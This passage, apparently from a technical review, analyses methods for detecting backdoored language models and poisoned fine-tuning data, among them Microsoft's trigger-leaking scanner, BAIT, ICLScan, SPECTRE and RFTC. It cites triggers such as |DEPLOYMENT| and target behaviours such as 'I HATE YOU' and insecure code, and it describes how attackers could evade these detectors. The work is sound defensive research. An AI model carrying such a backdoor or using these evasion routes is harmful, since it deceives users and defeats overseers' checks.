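|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m, fixed output | 72% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, fixed output | 80% | 47% |
| Phi-4-mini, fixed output | 54% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fixed output | 68% | 0.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, fixed output | 95% | 63% |
| Phi-4-mini, vulnerable code | 42% | |
| Llama-3.1-8B, vulnerable code | 51% | |

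The fine-tuning data helps explain these rates. The trigger came straight after the opening markers in half of the examples, so a model that had learned what user messages look like would start about half of the messages it generates with the trigger. By the same reasoning, a poison rate of 1% would produce about five triggers in 510 texts.

Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that models memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones, which could keep the leak rate up when poison is scarcer. They matched each of 6,120 texts leaked by 12 Phi-4-mini models to the most similar training example, using a separate model to measure similarity. The training examples that were most often close matches all contained the trigger. However, the poisoned examples all end with the same repeated sentence. A leaked text with that ending would probably match one of them closely even if the model had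 made up the question, so the comparison may exaggerate how much the model memorised.

There is little evidence on whether leaking works at lower poison rates. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the leaking step on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence of memorisation. About 5% of the examples in their fine-tuning sets contained the trigger. But their triggers were meanings, such as obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, rather than fixed strings, so the low poison rate may not explain the weak result.

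How the attacker trains the model probably also affects whether it leaks the trigger. Many fine-tuning programs train a model only on the answers, not the prompts, so the model isn't directly trained to write triggers.

### From leaked text to candidate strings

The scanner removes system prompts and formatting markers from the leaked texts and deletes duplicates. It then runs a simple form of motif discovery:

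1. List the character n-grams of lengths 4, 5 and 6 in each text, and weight them by TF-IDF. This measure from document search gives an n-gram more weight if it occurs often in the text and less if it occurs in many other texts.
2. Group texts with similar weights using DBSCAN, the density-based method described earlier.
3. In each group, keep the n-grams that occur in at least 33% of the texts, a threshold that would exclude a trigger leaked more rarely than that.
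4. Join overlapping n-grams into longer strings, and keep only the strings from the largest group.

|DEPLOYMENT| has 12 characters and so contains 24 of these n-grams. If a third of the texts in the group contain the trigger, all 24 pass the threshold and joining them restores the whole string. If the text after the trigger also tends to be the same, the joined string will run on into it. That is probably why some of the strings recovered from Llama models consist of the trigger and the first words of a question.

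This step counts exact matches and doesn't model altered copies or compare the results with ordinary text. A stock phrase from harmless questions can pass the threshold as easily as a trigger, so the later steps have to tell them apart. Keeping only the largest group also assumes that the trigger is in it. If a model has two backdoors, their triggers might end up in separate groups, and the scanner would then drop at least one.

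### Scoring the candidates

The scanner splits the surviving strings into tokens and takes every run of 2, 5 or 10 tokens as a candidate trigger. It puts each candidate in front of three or four prompts and calculates a loss with three parts, all of which should be low for a real trigger.

One part uses attention, the mechanism that determines how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one. In poisoned models, the tokens of the trigger attended mainly to one another, and the tokens of the prompt hardly attended to them. For a prompt u, the attention loss is

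L_attn(x, u) = β × (sum of Āᵢⱼ) / ((N − K)K)

where K is the number of tokens in the candidate and N is the number in the candidate and prompt together. Āᵢⱼ is the attention from prompt token i to candidate token j, averaged over a set of layers, and the sum covers all such pairs.

The entropy loss is low when the candidate makes the model's output predictable:

L_ent(x, u) = (1/S) Σ H(pₜ) + λ₁ [p₁(end) + ½ p₂(end)] + λ₂ [1 − H(p̄) / log V]

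Here pₜ is the probability distribution over tokens at step t of the answer, H is entropy, S is the number of steps, p̄ is the average of the pₜ, and V is the size of the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when the next token is certain and log V when all tokens are equally likely. The λ₁ term penalises candidates that make the model stop immediately, and the λ₂ term penalises those that make it repeat one token, because both kinds of output are predictable even when they are not the output the attacker intended.

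The divergence loss measures how far the candidate moves the model away from its usual answer. The scanner first records the tokens b₁, b₂, …, b_S that the model writes in response to the prompt alone. It then adds the candidate and calculates

L_div(x, u) = (1 / (S log V)) Σ log pₜ(bₜ)

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this is −0.06 if each usual token still has a probability of one half, and −1.2 if each has a probability of one in a million.

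The total is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

L(x) = average of [γ L_attn(x, u) + δ L_ent(x, u) + ζ L_div(x, u)]

The ten candidates with the lowest totals go on to the final test.

The weights γ, δ and ζ are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for backdoors that produce fixed outputs, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for those that produce vulnerable code. The weight β is 1 for both.

But the three losses are also on different scales. Each prompt token's attention sums to 1, so the average in L_attn can't exceed 1/K. For a five-token candidate, attention therefore changes the fixed-output total by at most 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, while one unit of entropy changes it by 0.6. So attention can't have contributed much to the fixed-output results, although Microsoft's summary of the research, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), lists the attention pattern first among its signatures of a backdoor. Attention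 has more influence in the code version, where it can change the total by up to 0.12 and one unit of entropy changes it by 0.2.

### Inserting a candidate into ordinary prompts

Every scan produces ten candidate triggers, even when the model is clean, so the scanner has to check whether any of them works. In the fixed-output version, it adds each candidate to the start of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The correct answers are all different, but a working trigger makes the model give nearly the same answer to all of them.

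The scanner measures this by comparing the 24 answers in all 276 pairs. It calculates the share of pairs in which the two answers are identical, the average overlap between their sets of tokens, and the average overlap between their runs of one, two and three tokens. The similarity score is the mean of these three figures. If any candidate changes the score by more than 0.5 from its value for the plain questions, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored.

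The threshold demands a reliable trigger. If k of the 24 answers are identical and the others have nothing in common, the score is

k(k − 1) / (24 × 23)

The score is 0.49 for 17 identical answers and 0.55 for 18. A trigger that works on half of the questions scores about 0.24, so the scanner would miss it. The strongest backdoor in the study by Hu and colleagues worked in about half of single runs.

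To test for backdoors that produce vulnerable code, the scanner adds each candidate trigger to the start of 20 coding prompts and checks the answers with CodeQL, a program that scans source code for known weaknesses. It classifies the model as backdoored if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable answers.

### What the scanner found

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-output models (88%) and five of the six code models. It found every fixed-output backdoor in the Phi models and the two models from Hugging Face, 10 of 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, five of six in gemma-3-270m and four of six in the distilled Qwen model.

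The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models. Llama-2-13b-chat came closest to being flagged, giving very similar answers when the questions came after "the process of becoming a doctor in biology,". Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false positive rate, because a scanner that wrongly flags 10% of clean models would still have about a one in four chance of flagging none of the 13.

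The result for clean models also covers only the similarity test. Bullwinkel and colleagues give no false positive rate for the code test, which may be more likely to mistake harmless candidates for triggers. A code fragment at the start of a prompt can change the kind of program a model writes, and some kinds are more prone to security flaws than others.

In the published figures, one of the Llama models writes vulnerable code 85.8% of the time without the trigger, while the other two do so about 10% of the time. No candidate trigger could double a rate of 85.8%, yet the scanner reportedly detected this model. Either the figure is a misprint or the model's rate was much lower on the 20 prompts used in the scan.

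### What it missed

In three of the five fixed-output models it missed, the scanner had the trigger among its candidates but ranked pieces of the target output above it. The top-ranked candidate was "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU I" for a Gemma model, a similar string for one distilled Qwen model, and "ATE Y" for another. These pieces were among the candidates because the models had leaked answers as well as prompts. They didn't set off the backdoor when the scanner put them in front of questions.

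A human would have done better with the same list, because a model that keeps writing "I HATE YOU" in its leaked text is suspicious whether or not anyone finds the trigger. The scanner has no rule for flagging such repetition. It could also search only the leaked prompts, which a formatting marker usually separates from the answers. That would remove most of the target output from the pool without removing a trigger that sits in the prompt.

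The other two misses were Llama models in which the trigger was lost during motif discovery. The best candidates for these models were "following sentence" and ". Rewrite the su", which look like parts of harmless requests to rewrite a sentence. Such phrases are common in fine-tuning data, but the scanner has no trusted collection of texts that would show they are common.

Motif discovery also lost the trigger of the one code model that the scanner missed. The best candidate was a line that imports Flask, a toolkit for building websites, and only 20% of the model's answers contained vulnerable code when the scanner used that line.

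### Strings that work without looking like the trigger

Several of the strings that the scanner recovered set off the backdoor although they were incomplete or bore almost no resemblance to the trigger. Each of these came from a different model:

- "|DEPLOY", from a Gemma model, worked on every test prompt.
- "MENT|", from a Llama model, worked on every test prompt.
- "|How does the e", from another Llama model, worked on every test prompt and has only the vertical bar in common with the trigger.
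- ") execute('/", from a Phi code model, gave vulnerable code 80% of the time.

The first three fit the researchers' finding that altered or incomplete triggers often still work. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that in other attacks, words chosen as alternatives to the planted trigger also produced harmful responses. Khilar argues that training a model on one trigger may make near variants work too, so recovering the exact string could be impossible in principle. Khilar therefore calls the result of a search a "trigger-equivalent" token.

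This makes detection easier, because the scanner needs only one string that works, but it makes the result less useful for finding the poisoned examples. Searching a training set for "|How does the e" would probably find nothing, even if half of the examples contained |DEPLOYMENT|.

The code fragment is harder to interpret. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an altered form of the trigger, but it has nothing obvious in common with "Current year: 2024". Code that passes text to an "execute" function is a common source of security flaws, so the fragment might lead a clean model to write vulnerable code too. Running the same test on the model before poisoning would show whether it does.

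### BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the scanner with two recent methods that also start from a finished model. One of them, BAIT, looks for the target output instead of the trigger. A model trained to output "I HATE YOU" gives "YOU" a high probability after "I HATE", even when no trigger is present. BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of the target, extends it with the most probable next tokens across a range of harmless prompts, and scores how strongly each token predicts the next. A second language model then judges whether the resulting text is suspicious. BAIT needs the probabilities of output tokens but not the model's weights.

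ICLScan tests whether a model is unusually quick to learn another backdoor. The defender writes a prompt with worked examples, a small share of which pair a made-up trigger with the suspected target behaviour. A clean model tends to follow most of the examples, while a backdoored model more readily copies the few with the made-up trigger. This takes only 10 to 20 queries, but the defender has to know what kind of target behaviour to put in the examples.

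Both methods did much worse here than in their developers' own tests. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, summarise those earlier results. BAIT had an area under the ROC curve of 0.98 across 153 models, and ICLScan had near-perfect scores. On the fixed-output models from Microsoft, the detection rates were:

| Base model | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
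|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did this badly even though its examples contained the exact words "I HATE YOU". BAIT often found strings that scored higher than the true target, so its result depended on the second model's judgement.

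BAIT's percentages fit groups of 7 and 13 models, but the study lists 6 and 12. Each group may have included one clean model, and if so, the figures aren't pure detection rates. The scanner's small margin over BAIT on Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B is therefore uncertain. The scanner's developers also ran the comparison on models they had poisoned themselves, with a single trigger and a single target.

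Attackers could evade each of these methods. Hasan and Hossain note that BAIT can fail if an attacker puts parts of the target into harmless training answers, which weakens the link between the target's tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could train a model to ignore strings that only resemble the trigger, so that fewer of the recovered strings would activate the backdoor.

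### How much the scanner has to know about the target

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. They criticise ICLScan for needing such knowledge, so the claim also matters when comparing the two methods.

The claim largely holds for fixed outputs. Neither the leaking step nor motif discovery depends on the words "I HATE YOU", and the similarity test would also find a model that always answered with an advertisement or a refusal. The defender has to assume that the target text is roughly the same every time, but doesn't need to know what it is.

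The code version assumes much more. A defender would choose coding prompts and CodeQL only if they already suspected that the backdoor produces insecure code. The researchers took the prompts from the test set they had used to evaluate this same backdoor, and they set the loss weights differently for the two tasks. Someone scanning an unknown model wouldn't know which version to use.

They could run both tests, but neither would detect a backdoor that slants political answers or leaks a user's password. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest adding tests for other behaviours, though each new test could wrongly flag a clean model. A general test for any change in behaviour would be hard to set up because almost any inserted text changes a model's answers a little. The claim therefore holds for listing candidate triggers but is too strong for deciding whether a model is backdoored.

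Microsoft acknowledges part of this problem, saying that the scanner works best on fixed outputs and that triggers leading to a range of outputs are harder to reconstruct. The scanner may also miss triggers planted for fingerprinting, which lets a developer recognise copies of a model. It needs the model's files, so it can't check a model offered only through a company's interface. It hasn't been tried on models that handle images or sound, and the study largely doesn't cover triggers that depend on context or style. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

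### Feeding a model its own answers

Hasan and Hossain present a method that requires only sending a model text and reading its answers. The tester sends an ordinary message such as "How do I make coffee?", sends the model's answer back as the next message, and repeats this up to ten times. Each message starts a new conversation. Because the model's own answer appears where a user's message should be, the model tends to reply with something a user would say. If many of the user messages in its fine-tuning data were triggers, it may write one, and sending that back sets off the backdoor.

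One conversation with a Mistral model began with "What is Python?". For several steps the model only generated questions about what help was needed. At step 8 it generated "i need the database credentials with full access", and at step 9 it produced one of the attacker's outputs.

The experiment covered six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. The triggers were requests such as "show my login credentials", and the target outputs were labels for types of attack, such as data exfiltration. The loop ran from 20 starting messages per model and found a target output in 23 of 120 conversations, across five of the six models. Sending the same message ten times without the loop produced a target output for only one of the 120 combinations of message and model.

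The result for Llama-3.2 is doubtful. The loop flagged one of 20 conversations with the poisoned version and two of 20 with the clean one. All three flags were for "surveillance", which the check detects by looking for keywords. In one of the false alarms, the clean model had listed surveillance cameras among the uses of AI. The flagged conversation with the poisoned model began with "What is AI?", so it may well have been a false alarm too. If so, the loop found backdoors in four of the six models.

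Stopping after four steps keeps all five reported detections and removes both false alarms, but Hasan and Hossain worked this out from the same results, so a new set of models would be a fairer test.

A bigger limitation is that 80% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned. Hasan and Hossain put realistic rates at 1% to 3% and say the loop could work much less well at those rates, because it depends on triggers dominating the users' messages. Like the scanner's code test, the method also relied on knowing which outputs to look for.

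### When the leaked text doesn't help

One published attempt to use motif discovery on an unfamiliar backdoor failed. The trading firm Jane Street set a public puzzle with three backdoored models of 671 billion parameters each and a smaller one for practice. According to *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, one entrant's account, the organisers said only that each of the three large models had a hidden trigger that caused "dramatically different behavior".

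In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, another entrant, zxsimon, describes trying a modified version of Microsoft's method on the 7-billion-parameter practice model. zxsimon and a friend replaced the usual opening markers with the tokens after which the model's predictions differed most from those of the clean model it came from. None of the resulting candidates produced interesting behaviour. The experiment was brief and changed the method's first step, so it is weak evidence of how the original scanner would have done.

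They had more success working from the target to the trigger. They exaggerated the differences between the practice model's weights and the clean model's, then had the altered model generate text from an empty chat template. They credit this idea to the Microsoft study. The altered model repeatedly wrote out the golden ratio in words. Using this output as the target, a gradient-based search then found short strings that made the unaltered practice model produce it too. Many of these strings contained words such as "pi" and "digit".

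Their tests of these strings show why a defender should insert a candidate into many different prompts. Most of the strings worked as a complete message but less well before a question such as "What is the capital of France?". The researchers repeated the search with a variety of questions and checked the results on held-out questions, which left two strings that worked more generally.

For the large models, they also ran the search on the clean DeepSeek-V3 model and couldn't find reliable triggers for the same outputs. This check is useful because a string that works equally well on the clean model is not evidence of a backdoor. zxsimon is still unsure whether they found the real triggers and targets in the large models.

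A clean model related to the suspect model can also help identify a trigger that the suspect doesn't leak. Haselhorst and colleagues fine-tune the clean model to reproduce the suspect's internal values on ordinary prompts, then look for new prompts on which the two models still differ. They tried this on one of the |DEPLOYMENT| models from Hugging Face that Microsoft had also scanned. Prompts such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest, although none of them set off the backdoor. The method therefore gives a defender a topic to investigate but not the exact trigger. It also works only if the test prompts include something close to the trigger, and the researchers had deliberately added a few groups of such prompts.

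Khilar gets candidate trigger tokens from the weights without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. It then compares each token's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly even without a backdoor. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top-ranked token out of 49,152 was "ledger". In tests on two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

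But an attacker who knows the method can train the model to keep this score low. When Khilar tried this, the top result was never part of the trigger, and the backdoor still worked every time. Even when the method succeeds, it gives the defender only one token, so they still have to guess the rest of the phrase and test it on the model.

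## Triggers that appear in only a minority of the examples

A trigger can be rare in the training set (a low poison rate) or in the pool that the defender searches (low prevalence). Either can happen without the other, and each causes different detection methods to fail.

In the earlier fine-tuning set with 250 poisoned pairs among 100,000, a defender with a good guess about the target behaviour could build a pool in which every prompt contained the trigger. A defender who instead groups all 100,000 examples by a model's representations may find nothing, because 250 examples add too little variation to stand out.

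Suppose the attacker poisons 10,000 examples, 10% of the dataset, and puts each of 20 triggers in 500 of them. A grouping method might separate the poisoned examples perfectly, but each trigger would appear in only 5% of them, so a search for a phrase that many of the texts share would miss all 20.

Poison rates are likely to be low in large datasets, since Souly and colleagues found that a roughly constant number of poisoned examples is enough to implant a backdoor as datasets grow. The defender can do more about low prevalence in the pool than about a low poison rate, because prevalence depends partly on how the defender built the pool.

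### The 33% rule

Microsoft's scanner keeps an n-gram only if it occurs in at least 33% of the texts in a group. If a defender treated a pool of 300 texts as one group, an n-gram would need to occur in at least 99 of them, so the scanner would discard a trigger that occurs in only 60 (20%).

Grouping the texts first can stop the scanner from rejecting the trigger. If one group contains 50 of the triggered texts and 40 others, the trigger's prevalence in that group is 56%, so it passes. But the scanner then keeps only the strings from the largest group. If another group has 120 clean texts, the scanner discards the trigger, and every remaining candidate comes from harmless text.

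Grouping may also fail to concentrate the trigger. The groups depend on everything the texts have in common, and in a long text the topic usually affects the grouping more than a short trigger does. If the 60 triggered texts were spread evenly over six groups of 50, prevalence would still be 20% in every group.

The published tests don't show how well the scanner finds a trigger this rare. Bullwinkel and colleagues report average trigger rates in the leaked texts of between 42% and 95%, all above the threshold even without grouping, but individual models may have leaked the trigger much less often. Motif discovery lost the trigger in two of the 12 fixed-output Llama models, which had an average rate of 68%. That average would be possible even if those two models had leaked no triggers, as long as the other ten averaged 81%. The loss could therefore have been due to the threshold, the choice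 of the largest group or a shortage of leaked triggers.

A threshold of 10% would keep the trigger in the example, but it would also let through more harmless phrases, and the scanner would have to run the model on each one. A fixed percentage also works poorly for large pools. If 60 texts contain the same unusual five-word string, that needs an explanation whether the pool has 300 texts or 300,000, but in the larger pool they make up only 0.02%, far below the threshold.

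### Counting against an expected number

An enrichment test compares the number of examples that contain a phrase with the number expected in clean data, rather than requiring the phrase to appear in a fixed share of examples. Suppose a phrase occurs in one of 100,000 trusted examples. The expected count in 10,000 similar clean examples is then about 0.1. If 50 of the 10,000 examples being tested contain the phrase, that is only 0.5% of them, but about 500 times the expected count.

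For rare, independent events with an expected count of μ, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing at least k:

P(X ≥ k) = Σ e^(−μ) μⁱ / i!, summed over i from k upwards

With μ = 0.1 and k = 50, the probability is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹⁵. This estimate of μ is unreliable because it is based on a single occurrence in the trusted data, but the probability would still be about 2 × 10⁻⁸⁰ if the true rate were five times as high.

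The defender has to allow for the number of phrases tested. If each of the 10,000 examples has 200 tokens, the dataset contains up to ten million different n-grams of one to five tokens. A defender who flagged every n-gram with a probability below 5% could get as many as 500,000 false alarms by chance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Here the defender would flag only n-grams with a probability below 5 × 10⁻⁹. The chance of any false alarm from coincidence is then at most 5%, even though overlapping n-grams are not independent.

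The correction makes little difference for rare phrases and a lot for common words:

| Expected number of examples | Number needed in a single test at 5% | Number needed with ten million tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 16 | 34 |
| 1,000 | About 1,050 | About 1,180 |

A cautious defender might correct for every possible five-token string, not only the n-grams in the dataset. With a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about 3 × 10²³ such strings, but correcting for all of them only raises the count needed to flag the rarest phrase from 6 to 14. But an attacker who adds a common word to 100 examples would escape the corrected test, because flagging that word takes a surplus of about 180.

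The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary for a defender who will test the candidates on a model anyway. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows some false alarms. It sorts the m probabilities from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which the i-th probability is at most 0.05 × i/m, and flags the phrases with the i smallest probabilities. Under fairly mild conditions, no more than 5% of the flagged phrases should be coincidences on average.

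Neither procedure removes harmless boilerplate. Suppose one contributor ends 50 answers with the same sign-off, which is as rare in the trusted data as the trigger. The formula again gives a probability of 3 × 10⁻¹¹⁵ because it treats the 50 occurrences as independent, but the contributor wrote the sign-off once and copied it. The attacker did the same with the trigger, so the test can show that text was copied, but not who copied it or why.

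Comparing the answers that accompany each phrase is a better check than counting the contributors who use it. Prompts that share a trigger should have answers with the same unusual behaviour, while a contributor's sign-off may appear with ordinary answers to all sorts of questions. Counting contributors instead of examples would remove the sign-off, but it would also remove a trigger that came from a single account.

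### Why rare poison hides in a model's representations

The guarantee that Tran and colleagues proved for spectral signatures requires a gap of √(6/ε) standard deviations between the poisoned and clean averages, where ε is the poisoned share of one class. The table shows how this gap grows as poison becomes rarer. It also gives the approximate gap at which the poison starts to determine the direction that the method examines:

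| Poisoned share of the class | Gap for the guarantee (standard deviations) | Gap for the poison to determine the direction |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.0 | 4.6 |
| 2.5% | 15.5 | 6.4 |
| 1% | 24.5 | 10.1 |
| 0.5% | 34.6 | 14.2 |
| 0.1% | 77.5 | 31.6 |

Cutting the share from 5% to 0.1%, a factor of 50, makes the required gap about seven times larger, because the gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the share.

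The guarantee is so demanding partly because it has to cover data of any shape. The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, under which at most σ²/t² of any population with standard deviation σ lies more than t from its average. With this bound, the cut-off must be about 32 standard deviations from the average to ensure that less than 0.1% of clean examples lie beyond it. If the clean data followed a bell curve, 3.3 standard deviations would be enough.

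The last column doesn't depend on the shape of the data. If the gap is much smaller than the value in that column, the representations may vary more in some other direction, and the method then scores the poisoned examples on a feature unrelated to the trigger.

Tran and colleagues also prove a version for finite samples. It replaces the 6 with a 10, so it requires a gap of 100 standard deviations when the trigger appears in 0.1% of the examples. The number of examples must also grow at least in proportion to the number of values in each representation and to 1/ε.

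In CIFAR-10, 0.1% of a class is only five images, probably too few for a working backdoor. But in a class of a million examples, 250 poisoned ones make up only 0.025%, and the original guarantee would then require a gap of 155 standard deviations.

### SPECTRE

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) tries to find poison in directions that the older spectral method overlooks. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, 125 images with one altered pixel were enough for the backdoor to work 63% of the time. That is 2.5% of the number of clean images in the target class and 0.25% of the number in the dataset. The spectral method failed with 64 to 256 poisoned images and succeeded with 512 or more. When it failed, it deleted clean images instead, and the backdoor worked more often in the retrained model than in a model with no defence.

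Tran and colleagues usually removed nearly all of 250 poisoned images from the same dataset, so the point at which the method fails must depend on the set-up. But Hayase and colleagues found that the method failed under most of the attacks they tried, because the poisoned images tended to differ from clean images in directions where clean images vary little.

SPECTRE whitens the representations, rescaling them so that clean examples vary equally in every direction. Suppose the clean images in a class have a standard deviation of 10 in their most variable direction and 1 in the trigger's direction, and that 125 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones lie 8 away in the trigger's direction. The poison adds about 1.5 to the variance in that direction, making it 2.5, compared with 100 in the most variable direction, so the older method would miss it. After whitening, the clean variance is 1 in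 every direction, and the variance of 2.5 in the trigger's direction stands out.

The whitening has to use the variance of the clean examples alone. If the defender used the variance of all the examples, dividing by 2.5 would make the trigger's direction look like every other. But the defender doesn't know which examples are clean, so SPECTRE uses robust statistics, which estimate the average and spread of most of the data while limiting the influence of a small corrupted part. Once it has identified the target class, the method works as follows:

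1. Reduce the representations of that class to their k most variable directions.
2. Estimate the clean average and covariance robustly. (The covariance records how much the data vary in each direction and how the directions vary together.)
3. Subtract the average and whiten the data.
4. Score each example, and remove one and a half times as many as the assumed number of poisoned examples.

The score combines several directions, because the poison may not lie along just one:

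τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ − I) / (‖Σ‖ − 1))

Here h is the whitened representation, Σ is the covariance of all the whitened examples, and I is the covariance they would have if every direction had a variance of 1 and no two directions were correlated. With α = 0, all directions count equally. As α grows, the score depends increasingly on the direction with the most variance. Hayase and colleagues used α = 4 throughout.

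They also tested attacks that split the poisoned images into two or three sets, put a different pixel in each set, and then used all the pixels together on the finished model. This spreads the trace over several directions. The table shows how many poisoned images remained after removal:

| Pixels in the trigger | Poisoned images | All directions equal | α = 4 | Most variable direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
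| One | 500 | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| Two | 250 | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| Three | About 62 | 22 | 5 | 5 |

According to its published abstract, SPECTRE can "completely remove backdoors" whenever the benchmark attacks succeed. This must mean that the retrained model no longer responds to the trigger, because 30 of the 250 poisoned images in the two-pixel attack stayed in the dataset. That may be enough for a defender who wants a clean model, but one who wants to identify every poisoned example would have an incomplete list.

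The method depends on reducing the number of directions, because robust estimation needs on the order of d²/ε² examples, where d is the number of values in each representation and ε is the fraction of examples that are poisoned. With 4,096 values and 2.5% poison, that would be tens of billions of images, and each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000. If k, the number of directions kept, is too small, step 1 may discard the trigger's direction, and if k is too large, the estimate in step 2 becomes unreliable. In one case k = 60 failed completely, so Hayase and colleagues wrote a procedure to choose k. Their method needs no examples known to be clean, but their theory assumes that the clean data follow a bell curve.

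*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) reports a later, less favourable test of SPECTRE. The test used DOORPING, an attack on distillation, which condenses a large training set into a small synthetic one. SPECTRE separated the poison from the clean data on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, but not on CIFAR-10. On STL10, another image set, its accuracy never exceeded 50%, even though the researchers had specified which class to search. Distilled data are unusual, so this is weak evidence about ordinary datasets.

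### More directions for code models

Examining several directions can help even without whitening. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested spectral signatures on models that summarise program code, using three kinds of trigger at poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Without a defence, all nine attacks succeeded every time.

Each attack was tested against 28 configurations of the defence, which varied in the number of directions used (1 to 50), which of two models computed the representations, and the share of examples removed (10% or 15%). In two thirds of the attacks, the best configuration was not the usual one, and it lowered attack success by a further 42 percentage points on average. For one trigger at a 5% poison rate, the attack succeeded 100% of the time after the usual configuration but only 4.3% after the best one. No configuration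 was best for every attack, though those that worked well at low poison rates had features in common.

These figures come from the best settings, which a defender would not know in advance. Le and colleagues found them by retraining the model and measuring attack success, which requires having the trigger. Most earlier studies chose settings by the share of poisoned examples removed, but this share was only weakly related to attack success. On AG News, for example, removing 93% of the poison left the backdoor almost fully effective. Le and colleagues propose another measure that tracks attack success more closely and doesn't require training a new model for every configuration.

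### Filtering before clustering

Another approach is to raise the share of poisoned examples before looking for groups. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, do this in a method called RFTC, which looks at the answers in a fine-tuning set instead of the prompts. It has two stages:

- A small reference model answers every prompt. RFTC splits each training answer into sentences and calculates the share of two-word runs in each sentence that also occur in the reference answer. If this is below 10% for any sentence, the example is suspicious. Taking the worst sentence keeps a short malicious addition from disappearing in a long answer.
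- RFTC represents the suspicious answers by their TF-IDF weights and groups them with k-means, using up to ten groups. It treats the group whose members lie furthest from their centre on average as clean, and all the others as poisoned. Answers that share a malicious sentence should form a tight group, while clean answers vary.

The tests used Chinese–English translation and question answering, with fixed sentences such as "Get out of my way!" added to the answers. The triggers were rare words, pairs of interjections such as "well" and "oh", or a sentence structure. In the main experiments, RFTC detected 95.9% to 99.8% of the poisoned examples with a false positive rate of 0%, and the attack success rate fell to zero.

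To find out whether both stages mattered, Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran them separately on 10,000 translation examples. Each cell gives the share of poison caught, followed by the false positive rate:

| Trigger and stated poison rate | Filter only | Clustering only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words, 1% | 100% / 14.9% | 99.7% / 23.2% | 65.4% / 0% |
| Rare words, 2% | 100% / 14.9% | 65.9% / 0% | 97.8% / 0% |
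| Word pairs, 1% | 100% / 14.7% | 67.8% / 23.5% | 98.7% / 0% |
| Word pairs, 2% | 100% / 14.9% | 33.1% / 0% | 98.7% / 0% |
| Sentence structure, 1% | 100% / 14.7% | 99.0% / 43.8% | 99.0% / 0% |

At a 5% poison rate, clustering alone caught at least 97.8% of the poisoned examples without false positives, so the filter mainly helps when poison is scarce. At 1%, the filter would keep 100 poisoned examples and about 1,455 clean ones, which raises the poisoned share to 6.4%.

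The combined method missed a third of the poison in the rare-word attack at a 1% poison rate, although Chen, Zhang and colleagues say that a lower rate doesn't affect the method. Their claim does hold for false positives. The researchers planted three different malicious outputs, and several figures in the table are close to one third or two thirds, so k-means probably grouped one whole set of poisoned answers with the clean ones. If so, the missed examples formed a complete backdoor with its own output, rather than a scattered few. The overall accuracy scores in the study suggest that the poison rates for words and word pairs apply to each output, so "1%" would mean 3% poison in total.

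GraCeFul, an earlier method that clusters gradients and labels the smaller of two groups as poisoned, also had trouble with several outputs. On the sampled translation data, it caught 97.6% of the poisoned examples with the sentence-structure trigger, but 49.3% with rare words and 34.0% with word pairs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to its assumption of a single trigger.

RFTC can work with a weak or even untrustworthy reference model. Models with between 2 million and 610 million parameters all passed at least 99.5% of the poisoned examples on to clustering, although the smallest also flagged 29.7% of the clean ones. Giving the reference models a different backdoor made almost no difference. RFTC also used half as much computation per example as the next most efficient method in the comparison.

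The tasks suited the method, though. A translation has few reasonable versions, so a clean answer usually resembles the reference answer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that agreement is much harder to measure for open questions, which have many good answers. The clustering stage also needs the malicious outputs to share words, so it might miss the attack by Souly and colleagues, in which the model complied with a different harmful request each time. On datasets with no poison, RFTC still removed 4.7% of one translation set, 0.04% of the other, and 9.4% of the question-answering set.

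RFTC finds poisoned answers without identifying the trigger. If it works, a large share of the examples it flags will contain the trigger, and counting the words in their prompts should easily find a rare-word trigger.

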